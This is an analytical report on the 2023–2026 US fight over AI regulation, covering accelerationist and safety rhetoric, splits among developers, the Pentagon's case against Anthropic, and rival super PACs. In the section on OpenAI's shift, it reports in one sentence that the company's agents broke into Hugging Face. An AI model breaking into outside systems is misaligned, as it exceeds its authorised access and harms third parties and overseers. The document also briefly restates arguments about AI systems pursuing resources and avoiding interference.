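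"Decel", short for "decelerationist", describes what a person wants rather than what they predict. It comes from the same vocabulary as e/acc, and by October 2023 Andreessen was listing "deceleration" among his enemies. The word is hostile, but it accurately describes someone who signed the pause letter. It doesn't fit someone who only supported SB 53, which doesn't require anyone to slow down.

### "Accelerationist" and "AI safety"

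"Accelerationism" also began as a critic's word. The theorist Benjamin Noys popularized it around 2010 as a label for writers who wanted to push capitalism's own tendencies further, and the philosopher Nick Land became the best known of them. Violent white supremacists use the same word for their hope of hastening society's collapse, so it can mislead readers who know only that meaning.

Many technologists nonetheless call themselves accelerationists. Andreessen wrote "We believe in accelerationism" in October 2023, and Prospect reports that he also embraced the label "TESCREAList". Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had coined the acronym TESCREAL to criticize a bundle of ideologies that people in AI often discuss. One of these is effective altruism, so the label groups Andreessen with many of the people he attacks.

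"Accelerationist" becomes misleading when critics apply it too broadly. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* applies "these accelerationists" to Trump's billionaire backers in Silicon Valley, but Musk, the largest donor among them, had signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047. The label fits Mozilla even less well, since it had concerns about that bill but does not oppose regulation. Calling every opponent of a bill an accelerationist makes a disagreement about its wording look like a disagreement about whether AI needs any limits. Dazed also pairs "doomers" with "accelerationists", but notes that accelerationists differ on fundamental beliefs.

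Some critics diagnose their opponents as well as label them. In *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, a post on a personal blog, Clarke calls AI accelerationism "vaguely psychopathic". Andreessen had already called concern about AI risk a "cult" and compared it to movements that expect the end of the world. Neither claim helps to decide whether a particular law is a good idea.

The advocates' name for themselves also has faults. "AI safety" implies that their opponents are against safety, much as "techno-optimist" implies that Andreessen's opponents dislike technology. It is also vague enough for others to adopt. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes how people who feared extinction gave up "AI safety" after groups with smaller concerns began using it. They moved to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. Yudkowsky then coined a clearer name, "AI notkilleveryoneism".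 The article is critical of these advocates, but Andreessen told a similar story in 2023. In both accounts, other critics of AI took over the advocates' names, while accelerationists called the advocates doomers.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen (2023) set out his wider beliefs in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on October 16. Fortune (2023) counted 15 parts and 113 uses of the phrase "We believe". The manifesto is mostly about growth, markets and cheap energy, but it also presents AI as a "universal problem solver" that could cure diseases and prevent car crashes.

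The manifesto opens by listing things "we are told" about technology, such as that it takes jobs and ruins the environment. Andreessen explains who he thinks is behind these claims only near the end, in a part called "The Enemy". He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" that has gone by twelve names. The first is "existential risk", and the others include "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "de-growth".

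These ideas have little in common except that Andreessen thinks they hold technology back. Insurers and banks practice risk management to make money, and many people who worry about existential risk want faster economic growth. He calls the ideas a campaign but names no one who runs it and offers no evidence that their supporters worked together. Instead of citations, he lists "patron saints" to read, including Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Nick Land.

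He insists that his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas, which is difficult to maintain while accusing people of murder. He had already written that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". 404 Media paraphrased this as a claim that impeding AI in any way is murder, which is slightly stronger than what he wrote but follows from it, since he thinks every slowdown kills. His enemies also include the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" of people who play God with others' lives, and he says that those who hold the bad ideas suffer from resentment and rage.

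His claim that the precautionary principle "was invented" to stop civilian nuclear power is also doubtful. The principle holds that society should restrict a technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. Legal scholars usually trace it to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, which dealt largely with air pollution.

Reviewers disagreed about how much the list of enemies mattered to Andreessen's manifesto. Fortune (2023) argued the next day that both of his essays largely bashed his ideological opponents. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that most of the manifesto explained his faith in technology, and that he went too far only near the end. Axios' description fits the text better, since only one of the manifesto's 15 parts is about enemies. But that part may have been the most useful for recruiting. Benford and Snow use the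 term "boundary framing" for drawing a line between good and evil, and Andreessen's list let a nuclear engineer, a cryptocurrency investor and an AI founder see themselves as victims of the same people. He then invited readers to become "our allies".

### "Regulatory capture" and the effective altruist network

Economists have written since the 1970s about regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. In the AI dispute, the phrase usually means that large companies ask for rules their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Andreessen made this charge in June 2023 using an old comparison with Prohibition, when sincere Baptists wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. His bootleggers are the people who make money from regulation (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and he thought they usually win.

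Nobody accepts the label "regulatory capture" for their own position. Fortune (2023) noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said he opposed regulatory capture but had also recommended licenses for AI systems above a certain capability. The two positions are compatible if the license applies only to the largest developers. Trump's adviser David Sacks later accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Accelerationists could face the same charge, because a federal standard that blocks state laws might serve the companies and investors who paid to promote it.

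The claim that effective altruists run a coordinated network has more factual support. In June 2023, Andreessen wrote that the AI risk "cult" had wealthy donors, who until recently had included Sam Bankman-Fried. In October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder, was helping to pay for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

Shared funding is good evidence of a network. But by Diani's definition every social movement is a network, so the accusation is damaging only if someone directs the network centrally or hides it. Salon (2024), which is hostile to both camps, argues that the "doomers" did more to speed up the race toward AGI than the accelerationists, since many people from the rationalist and effective altruist communities went to work for leading AI companies. That is a reason to doubt central direction, because some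 members of the network are building the technology while others campaign to stop it.

### Do motives matter?

Each side accuses the other of acting out of self-interest. Andreessen argued that anyone who receives a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, an investor with billions of dollars in AI companies is a bootlegger too, and critics of Leading the Future say roughly this. Andreessen also suggested that AI developers exaggerate the danger to make their work seem important. Someone could reply that investors exaggerate the benefits for the same reason.

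Suppose that an accusation of this kind is true. Let $D$ be the claim that a technology is dangerous and $S$ the event that an expert says it is. A listener should then update the odds of $D$ as follows:

$$\frac{P(D\mid S)}{P(\text{not } D\mid S)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(S\mid D)}{P(S\mid \text{not } D)}$$

If the listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and the expert is four times as likely to give a warning when it is, the warning should raise that to about 31%. If the expert would give the warning either way because his employer pays him to, the listener should stay at 10%. So a bad motive can make testimony worthless, but it isn't evidence that the testimony is false, and the same is true when an investor says that AI is safe.

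Motives matter even less when people can check the argument for themselves. Anyone can read SB 1047 and see that Andreessen Horowitz was wrong about its fine-tuning threshold. The firm's warning that fixed thresholds go out of date was good, even though the firm had money at stake. Motives matter most when only one side can see the evidence, as with a developer's private safety tests. Outside audits would reduce the need to trust the developer.

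Andreessen accepted part of this in 2023, when he wrote that impugning people's motives was not enough and offered arguments too. One was that AI is only mathematics and computers, so it can't want to kill anyone, any more than a toaster can. The usual reply is that a system doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal, and that acquiring resources and avoiding interference would help with almost any goal. Andreessen also complained that people who predict extinction rarely say what observation would prove them wrong. That is a fair question, and one could also ask him what would show that AI is dangerous.

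### Taking over the other side's words

Some of Andreessen's critics also called themselves techno-optimists. Marcus did so in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, where he argued that people who see risks should not be treated as the enemy. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, went further and proposed a middle position.

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, agreed that delaying technology usually does enormous harm, but he thought the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. He argued that air pollution fell and the ozone layer began to recover because people decided to fix these problems, not because of the "techno-capital machine" that Andreessen had praised. He also considered AI different from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind more capable than ours, and a mistake with it might leave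 no survivors. He thanked Sriram Krishnan, then at Andreessen Horowitz, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among others, for reviewing the essay.

Buterin called his position d/acc, keeping the accelerationists' suffix. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) expands the "d" to "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves more than those that help them do harm. Unchained quotes him complaining that both camps have too many plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He had asked people in informal polls on three platforms whether they would rather let someone monopolize a dangerous technology or delay it for ten years, and large majorities chose delay. The respondents were volunteers who saw his posts, so the polls don't measure public opinion.

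The weakness of d/acc is that its best examples are problems people survived for decades before solving them. If superintelligent AI allows only one attempt, as Buterin himself fears it might, defensive technology has to be ready before anyone knows exactly what it must defend against. His position also leaves open much of what legislators have to decide, such as whether a developer should need approval before releasing a model.

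Safety advocates have broadened their message beyond extinction. Benford and Snow call this frame extension, in which a movement adds concerns that matter to potential supporters. Utah's HB 286 combined plans for catastrophic risk with plans to protect children, and the nonprofits that sued five developers in November 2026 included a child safety group. Jobs are an older theme than they appear, because the pause letter of March 2023 already asked whether people should automate all of them away.

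AI safety advocates may have a good reason to talk about something other than extinction. In the American nuclear disarmament movement, activists who stressed the severity and urgency of the threat felt less able to do anything about it. A parent can more easily imagine winning a rule about chatbots than preventing extinction. But frame extension can also cause disputes over a movement's purpose. A particular risk for AI safety is that opponents can satisfy the new supporters separately, as Trump tried to do when he exempted child safety laws from his proposal to block state AI laws.

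Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns about AI. In three online experiments published in 2025, they showed 10,800 participants headlines about catastrophic AI risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained a greater concern than catastrophe throughout. This counts against the idea that "doomers" distract the public. The experiments didn't test whether they distract researchers or legislators, and reading a headline once is very different from hearing years of campaigning.

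The Los Angeles Times found in June 2026 that the super PAC networks on both sides, linked to Anthropic and to OpenAI's co-founder, had largely avoided advertisements that mention AI. The Anthropic-backed network, for example, praised a Utah Republican by quoting Trump's endorsement of her. The newspaper quoted Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, as saying that Leading the Future was trying to help candidates instead of "talking about their own issue all the time".

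The large exception was Alex Bores's Manhattan primary. The network that supported him praised the RAISE Act as a way to "hold big tech accountable", although much of the network's money came from a big AI company. Leading the Future's side attacked his past work at Palantir, a software company that has contracts with the immigration authorities, even though one of Palantir's founders had donated to Leading the Future. Bores said he had left Palantir because of the company's immigration work. Another advertisement mentioned Bankman-Fried's support for him in 2022 and included the question, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Opponents of a safety law were now using the safety advocates' own label, and their newer concern for children, against the legislator who wrote the law. Bores lost, but voters had also heard about Palantir and had several well-known candidates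 to choose from, so the result doesn't show which message worked.

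## Developers against developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and the industry's divisions

Much of the money on both sides of Alex Bores's primary came from the AI industry. The largest developers have disagreed about state laws since 2024, and some have changed their positions. These divisions fit poorly with a theory of two opposing movements, because one would expect companies to oppose laws that regulate them.

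### Where the companies stood

| | SB 1047, 2024 | State laws and preemption, 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed the moratorium on state laws; endorsed SB 53 | Supports state laws and stricter regulation |
| OpenAI | Opposed; wanted Congress to act | Asked for federal relief from state laws | Wants mandatory national rules; supports some state bills until Congress acts |
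| Google | Objected | Asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models | Signed the voluntary White House accord |
| Meta | Objected, mainly over open models | Created super PACs for state elections | Signed the accord |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Wanted preemption; helped launch Leading the Future | Still a main donor to Leading the Future |

The developers split most clearly over the moratorium. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. That same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the New York Times. This put Anthropic at odds with two of its largest investors, Google and Amazon, which had both invested billions in the company.

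OpenAI's position on regulation has changed the most. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate to license the most capable models. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and competition with China. That month OpenAI urged the White House to adopt AI as fast as private companies do. In its full submission, OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal agencies.

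On September 9, 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the company wanted Congress to set requirements for the most advanced systems, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports. OpenAI also backed four California bills and admitted that it had not endorsed some of them before. Governor Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day, so the announcement came too late to help them. The other two dealt with biological threats and children's use of chatbots.

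Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) slightly overstates the change. OpenAI did reverse its position on state laws, but on federal rules it returned to roughly what Altman had wanted in 2023. The change was also less sudden than it looked, because OpenAI's mid-2026 policy agenda already supported state efforts to align around SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

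The company attributed its new position to a recent jump in AI capabilities. It had other reasons to change, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and it was preparing to sell shares to a public that distrusted AI. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "want to pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is" (Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026)). So far OpenAI's support for federal rules has required little of it, because Congress has not passed any. A bill that delayed one of its releases would test that support more.

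By November 2026 even the companies that had fought state laws were discussing regulation. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and found that the proposals varied and lacked clear rules. One company can use "regulation" to mean an outside audit while another uses it to mean a bar on state audits.

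The split among developers may have helped create Leading the Future, the opposition's main fund. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress argued that the fund was a direct response to Anthropic's work on AI laws, and that without Anthropic "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily" (Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He knows the industry well but was not among the donors. The timing only partly supports his claim, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, two weeks after the fund launched. The donors could only have been reacting to Anthropic's earlier, more limited efforts, such as its letter on SB 1047 and its campaign against the moratorium.

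### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that some fear of AI was appropriate. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

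Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic preferred a national standard but could not accept a ten-year ban on state laws with nothing to replace them. He added that SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups, which were among its most important customers.

Sacks was clearly attacking Anthropic's support for regulation, because he named state laws as his complaint. But he exaggerated the company's influence. Most state AI bills in 2025 covered subjects Anthropic had nothing to do with, and the company endorsed SB 53 less than a week before the legislature passed it. The accusation that Anthropic uses fear to win favorable rules is harder to dismiss, since a company can believe its own warnings and still profit from them.

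### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News. One was Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home in August, while the legislature was considering SB 53, and that OpenAI wanted his communications about the bill.

OpenAI gave a lawsuit, rather than legislation, as its reason. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional business, and Encode had filed a brief supporting him. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were working with Musk, and that it had not opposed SB 53. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

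The lawsuit explains some of these demands well. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk, a rival, was paying the people who joined his side in court, and he had given $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which OpenAI also subpoenaed. The lawsuit doesn't easily explain the questions about SB 53, which had little bearing on OpenAI's corporate structure, or the subpoena to the Midas Project, a small watchdog that had taken no part in the case. The subpoenas probably arose from the Musk case, but OpenAI seems to have used them to learn about its political critics as well. Even a subpoena with a proper purpose can burden a group with a handful of employees, because the group has to pay lawyers to answer it.

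OpenAI then complained to NBC about the reporter but did not dispute his reporting. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, explains that the reporter's salary came from a fellowship at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which the Future of Life Institute partly funds. NBC added a disclosure to the story, which was fair because readers could not otherwise have known that a group in the story helped pay for it.

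### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic began with a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. According to Anthropic's later court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy and that September insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

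In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two measures if it did not give way. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security, or label it a "supply chain risk", which would treat it as a danger. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth's department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

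In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she found that the company's public criticism was a "substantial motivating factor" in the designation. The department's memorandum had cited Anthropic's contact with the press as grounds for raising the company's risk level.

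The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on September 25, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, while the statute in the California case requires an adversary. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation even if the company means well. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions".

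The statutes explain why one designation survived and the other did not, but the courts also disagreed about the facts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court accepted that Anthropic's speech was protected and that the government had harmed the company, yet found "no causal connection" between the speech and the harm, because it attributed the designation to the failed negotiations. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivering it, but the majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

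On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 18, when the administration opposed it, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). For now, the Pentagon can bar contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, but other federal agencies may use the model.

The appeals court is probably right about how the dispute began. Hegseth made his threat conditional on the contract terms, so Anthropic would presumably have kept its contract if it had accepted them. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, on terms that allowed all lawful uses, although Altman said it too ruled out domestic mass surveillance. But failed negotiations would only explain why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, not why Hegseth tried to keep every military contractor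 from doing any business with the company. The internal memorandum suggests that anger at Anthropic's public statements made the punishment heavier.

None of this shows that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for supporting AI laws. Anthropic backed the amended SB 1047 in 2024, and the department still gave it a contract the next year. Trump signed the safety accord with the company four days after his government won in the appeals court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave a contractual reason in November, complaining that "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do" (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He said the company's limits covered battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two limits Anthropic described.

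Others later connected the case to AI safety. A think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own warnings about frontier models when it urged the court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Anthropic had an unusual mix of supporters. Employees of OpenAI and Google backed it in the California case, and former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians backed its request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

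The case also departs from the usual argument between the two sides, in which accelerationists object to government telling developers how to build their models. Here, a government that accelerationists had helped elect penalized a developer for how it had trained a model. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

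### Conviction or advantage?

Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI in early 2021 over disagreements about safety, and they have since supported laws that bind their own company. The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence that their concern for safety is sincere. In February 2026 nobody knew how far the government would go, and by April the appeals court had credited evidence of canceled federal contracts and departing customers, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. A company that cared only about revenue could have signed the contract and left the government responsible for how it used Claude.

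A commercial explanation is still possible. Businesses may pay more for models from a company they consider careful, and researchers worried about AI may prefer to work there. Anthropic also sells largely to businesses, so laws on children's chatbots affect it less than they affect OpenAI or Meta. The dispute did not ruin Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock market listing so far, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But that outcome doesn't show that Anthropic expected to profit when it refused.

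Regulatory capture is a more specific commercial charge, but a fixed compliance cost would burden Anthropic more than its richest competitor. If a safety law cost each covered developer $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.14% of its revenue on it, based on the annual rate of about $7 billion that Amodei gave in October 2025. Google's parent company, which took in $350 billion in 2024, would spend about 0.003%, making the burden on Anthropic some fifty times as heavy. The laws Anthropic supported also exempt most startups. OpenAI, Google and Meta had, like Anthropic, published safety plans before SB 53 required them, which weakens the case that the rules favored Anthropic by requiring what it already did.

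Anthropic's convictions and its competitive interests usually favor the same actions, so its motives are easier to judge when the two conflict. It refused the Pentagon's terms at great risk, which suggests conviction, but in the same month it loosened its own safety policy, citing competition, which suggests self-interest. A mix of motives would explain both decisions. Anthropic's leaders seem to believe what they say about the dangers of AI, but they also believe that the company has to stay near the front of the industry to do any good, and that belief can justify almost anything that helps it compete. Outsiders have no reason to take the company's word on either point.

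### Dissent inside the companies

Company leaders don't always speak for their employees. When OpenAI's subpoenas became public in October 2025, Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

Greg Brockman's donations caused a longer quarrel. Before 2025 his largest political gift had been $5,400. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* summarizes a WIRED interview in which he defended his new spending as part of a mission "bigger than companies". He said he wanted to help politicians who supported AI even though it was unpopular. Some employees thought the sums went well beyond what the business needed.

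At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Lehane about OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future. On June 1 the company said publicly that Brockman and his wife had supported the network in a personal capacity. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found that one of the network's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". The Los Angeles Times says OpenAI's policy chief was reportedly involved in conceiving the group. Election records name the Brockmans, not the company, so OpenAI's statement about the money may be accurate, but it doesn't settle how much influence the company had.

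Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to the super PAC Guardrails Alliance to oppose their own president, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Another super PAC, Dream NYC, spent over $1.7 million to support Bores. Its two main donors were AI safety employees, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. These are large gifts for individuals, but the Brockmans had given more than a hundred times as much as the seven employees.

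The employees' ability to leave gave them more leverage. According to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, Semafor published internal messages in which staff warned that the super PAC was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive researchers to competitors such as Anthropic. In September Brockman dropped his planned second donation of $25 million. He called the super PAC a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). This fits Belfield's argument that scarce talent gives AI researchers power over their employers. The victory was limited, since the network had already spent money against Bores and kept the first $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in mid-October that he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit.

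Anthropic has dissenters as well. Jacob Coxon, who previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*). His complaint went beyond any disagreement between the two companies over state laws.

Later in 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking secret model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns". The three dispute this and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. They had argued for more cooperation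 between companies on safety and warned that some new designs could make AI systems harder to understand.

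## Rival super PACs and the copying of methods

The OpenAI employees who paid to oppose their own president used a super PAC, the same kind of organization he had funded. This could be emulation, in which one side adopts a method because it saw its opponent use it. But opponents can also use the same method because both copied somebody else, or because election law leaves only a few good ways to spend a lot of money. Dates alone can't show which explanation is right. Better evidence would be a copied feature that only the opponent's super PAC had, or a founder's account of where the idea came from.

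### From crypto to AI

The method came from the cryptocurrency industry. Its super PAC, Fairshake, works with two affiliates, Protect Progress for Democrats and Defend American Jobs for Republicans, so it can help candidates in either party's primary through a committee whose name suits that party's voters. In 2024 the network spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat who lost her Senate primary, and about $40 million to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Its advertisements rarely mentioned crypto. Few voters cared about the subject, so a politician who opposed the industry took a large risk for almost no gain.

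Leading the Future copied this design closely. The main committee collects money from large donors and passes it to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. According to HR NEWS (2026), Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist, leads the network with Fairshake's Josh Vlasto.

Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later. They also set up a committee for each party.

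| Network | Began | For Democrats | For Republicans | Related nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | 2023 | Protect Progress | Defend American Jobs | Stand With Crypto, created by a Fairshake donor |
| Leading the Future | August 2025 | Think Big | American Mission | Build American AI |
| Public First | Late 2025 | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Defending Our Values | Public First Action |
| Meta's state committees | August 2025 onward | Making Our Tomorrow | Forge the Future | None known |
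| Guardrails Alliance | June 2026 | One committee for both parties | One committee for both parties | None known |

Citation Needed's *Networks*, a guide based partly on election filings, reports that Public First's founders were responding to Leading the Future. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news report that draws on Politico, puts the turning point earlier, in May 2025, when the attempt to block state AI laws alarmed consumer advocates, antitrust groups and engineers who had grown rich from AI. In both accounts the other side's actions provoked Public First, but that doesn't show where its founders got their design. The crypto campaign had already used everything the two AI networks have in common, including the paired committees, the nonprofit and the advertisements that avoid mentioning the technology at issue, so Carson and Stewart could have taken these methods from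 either that campaign or Leading the Future.

Meta also pairs its committees, though it was not trying to counter Leading the Future and had no opponent to imitate. The most likely reason is that pairing works well in a country with separate party primaries. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unofficial tracker, lists a $45 million Meta committee for state races around the country and a $20 million one for California, in addition to the pair in the table. It had found only $1.9 million of actual spending by June 22. Overall, most AI money in state elections went to eight states, including California, Florida, Illinois and Texas, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

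The two main networks used their super PACs differently. By July, Leading the Future's committees had spent about $8 million, a third of their direct spending, against Democrats and nothing against Republicans. Public First's committees had spent 98% of theirs in support of candidates. Rogelberg quotes Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, who thinks both were sending signals to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future was warning that it would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First was promising to back those who did. On that reading, Public First offers politicians some protection against Leading the Future's attacks, a role with no obvious counterpart in the crypto campaign.

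The rival super PACs also concealed different things. Leading the Future names its largest donors, but it is harder to see who received the money. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission sent more than 90% of their spending that year to two of Leading the Future's Delaware corporations, which were registered on the same day with mail centers as their addresses.

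Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic's $40 million is only half of what Public First's nonprofit has raised. The other donors can stay anonymous. HR NEWS relays a report that Anthropic gave on the condition that nobody spend its money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that has other donors and also runs educational campaigns can pay for those campaigns with the restricted gift and spend more of everyone else's money on candidates. Axios found in second-quarter filings that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, donated $1 million directly to the Public First super PAC, and that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million.

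Democratic organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched Guardrails Alliance on June 18, 2026, with support from technology workers and labor unions. *A tech worker-backed PAC is bringing a $5M knife* (2026) describes it as a populist group that relies on small donations. It began with a $5 million budget and hoped to raise $15 million, according to WireByte's *Tech Workers Launch $5M PAC to Counter Big Tech's AI Lobbying* (2026), but had less than $400,000 in the bank at the end of June.

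Guardrails Alliance came closer than Public First to Leading the Future's method of punishing individuals. It spent more than $1 million each against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom American Mission had supported, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives a little over $1 million for the two campaigns together. Both candidates lost. Even this spending is weak evidence of copying, because American unions have campaigned against unfriendly incumbents for generations.

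If copying went both ways, accelerationists should have adopted the methods that AI safety groups used before they had super PACs, mainly research institutes, grants and fellowships that place people in government. Two possible examples are the grants Andreessen Horowitz began giving to open-source AI developers in 2023 and Sriram Krishnan's departure from the White House to start a policy institution. But technology firms had supported open-source programmers for decades, and libertarian institutes were training young staff for Washington long before AI safety groups were. No public statement shows that either Krishnan or the firm was imitating those groups. When accelerationists wanted a mass membership, they bought names for a list that resembled Stand With Crypto's, so crypto was the more likely model here too.

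### The Manhattan primary

The two networks fought each other directly at full strength only once, over the House seat Jerry Nadler was giving up in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first target. In early March 2026 the network announced it would spend $1 million to defeat him (Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026)). By the June 23 primary it had spent about $8 million through Think Big.

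Estimates of the money spent to help Bores range from $13 million to $19 million. HR NEWS gives the lowest figure, which counts the Public First network's reported spending. NDTV Profit puts Public First's share at $15 million. Rogelberg's $19 million covers pro-safety super PACs generally, so it probably includes smaller ones such as Dream NYC. By any of these counts, Bores's supporters in the AI industry spent well over one and a half times as much as his opponents in the industry.

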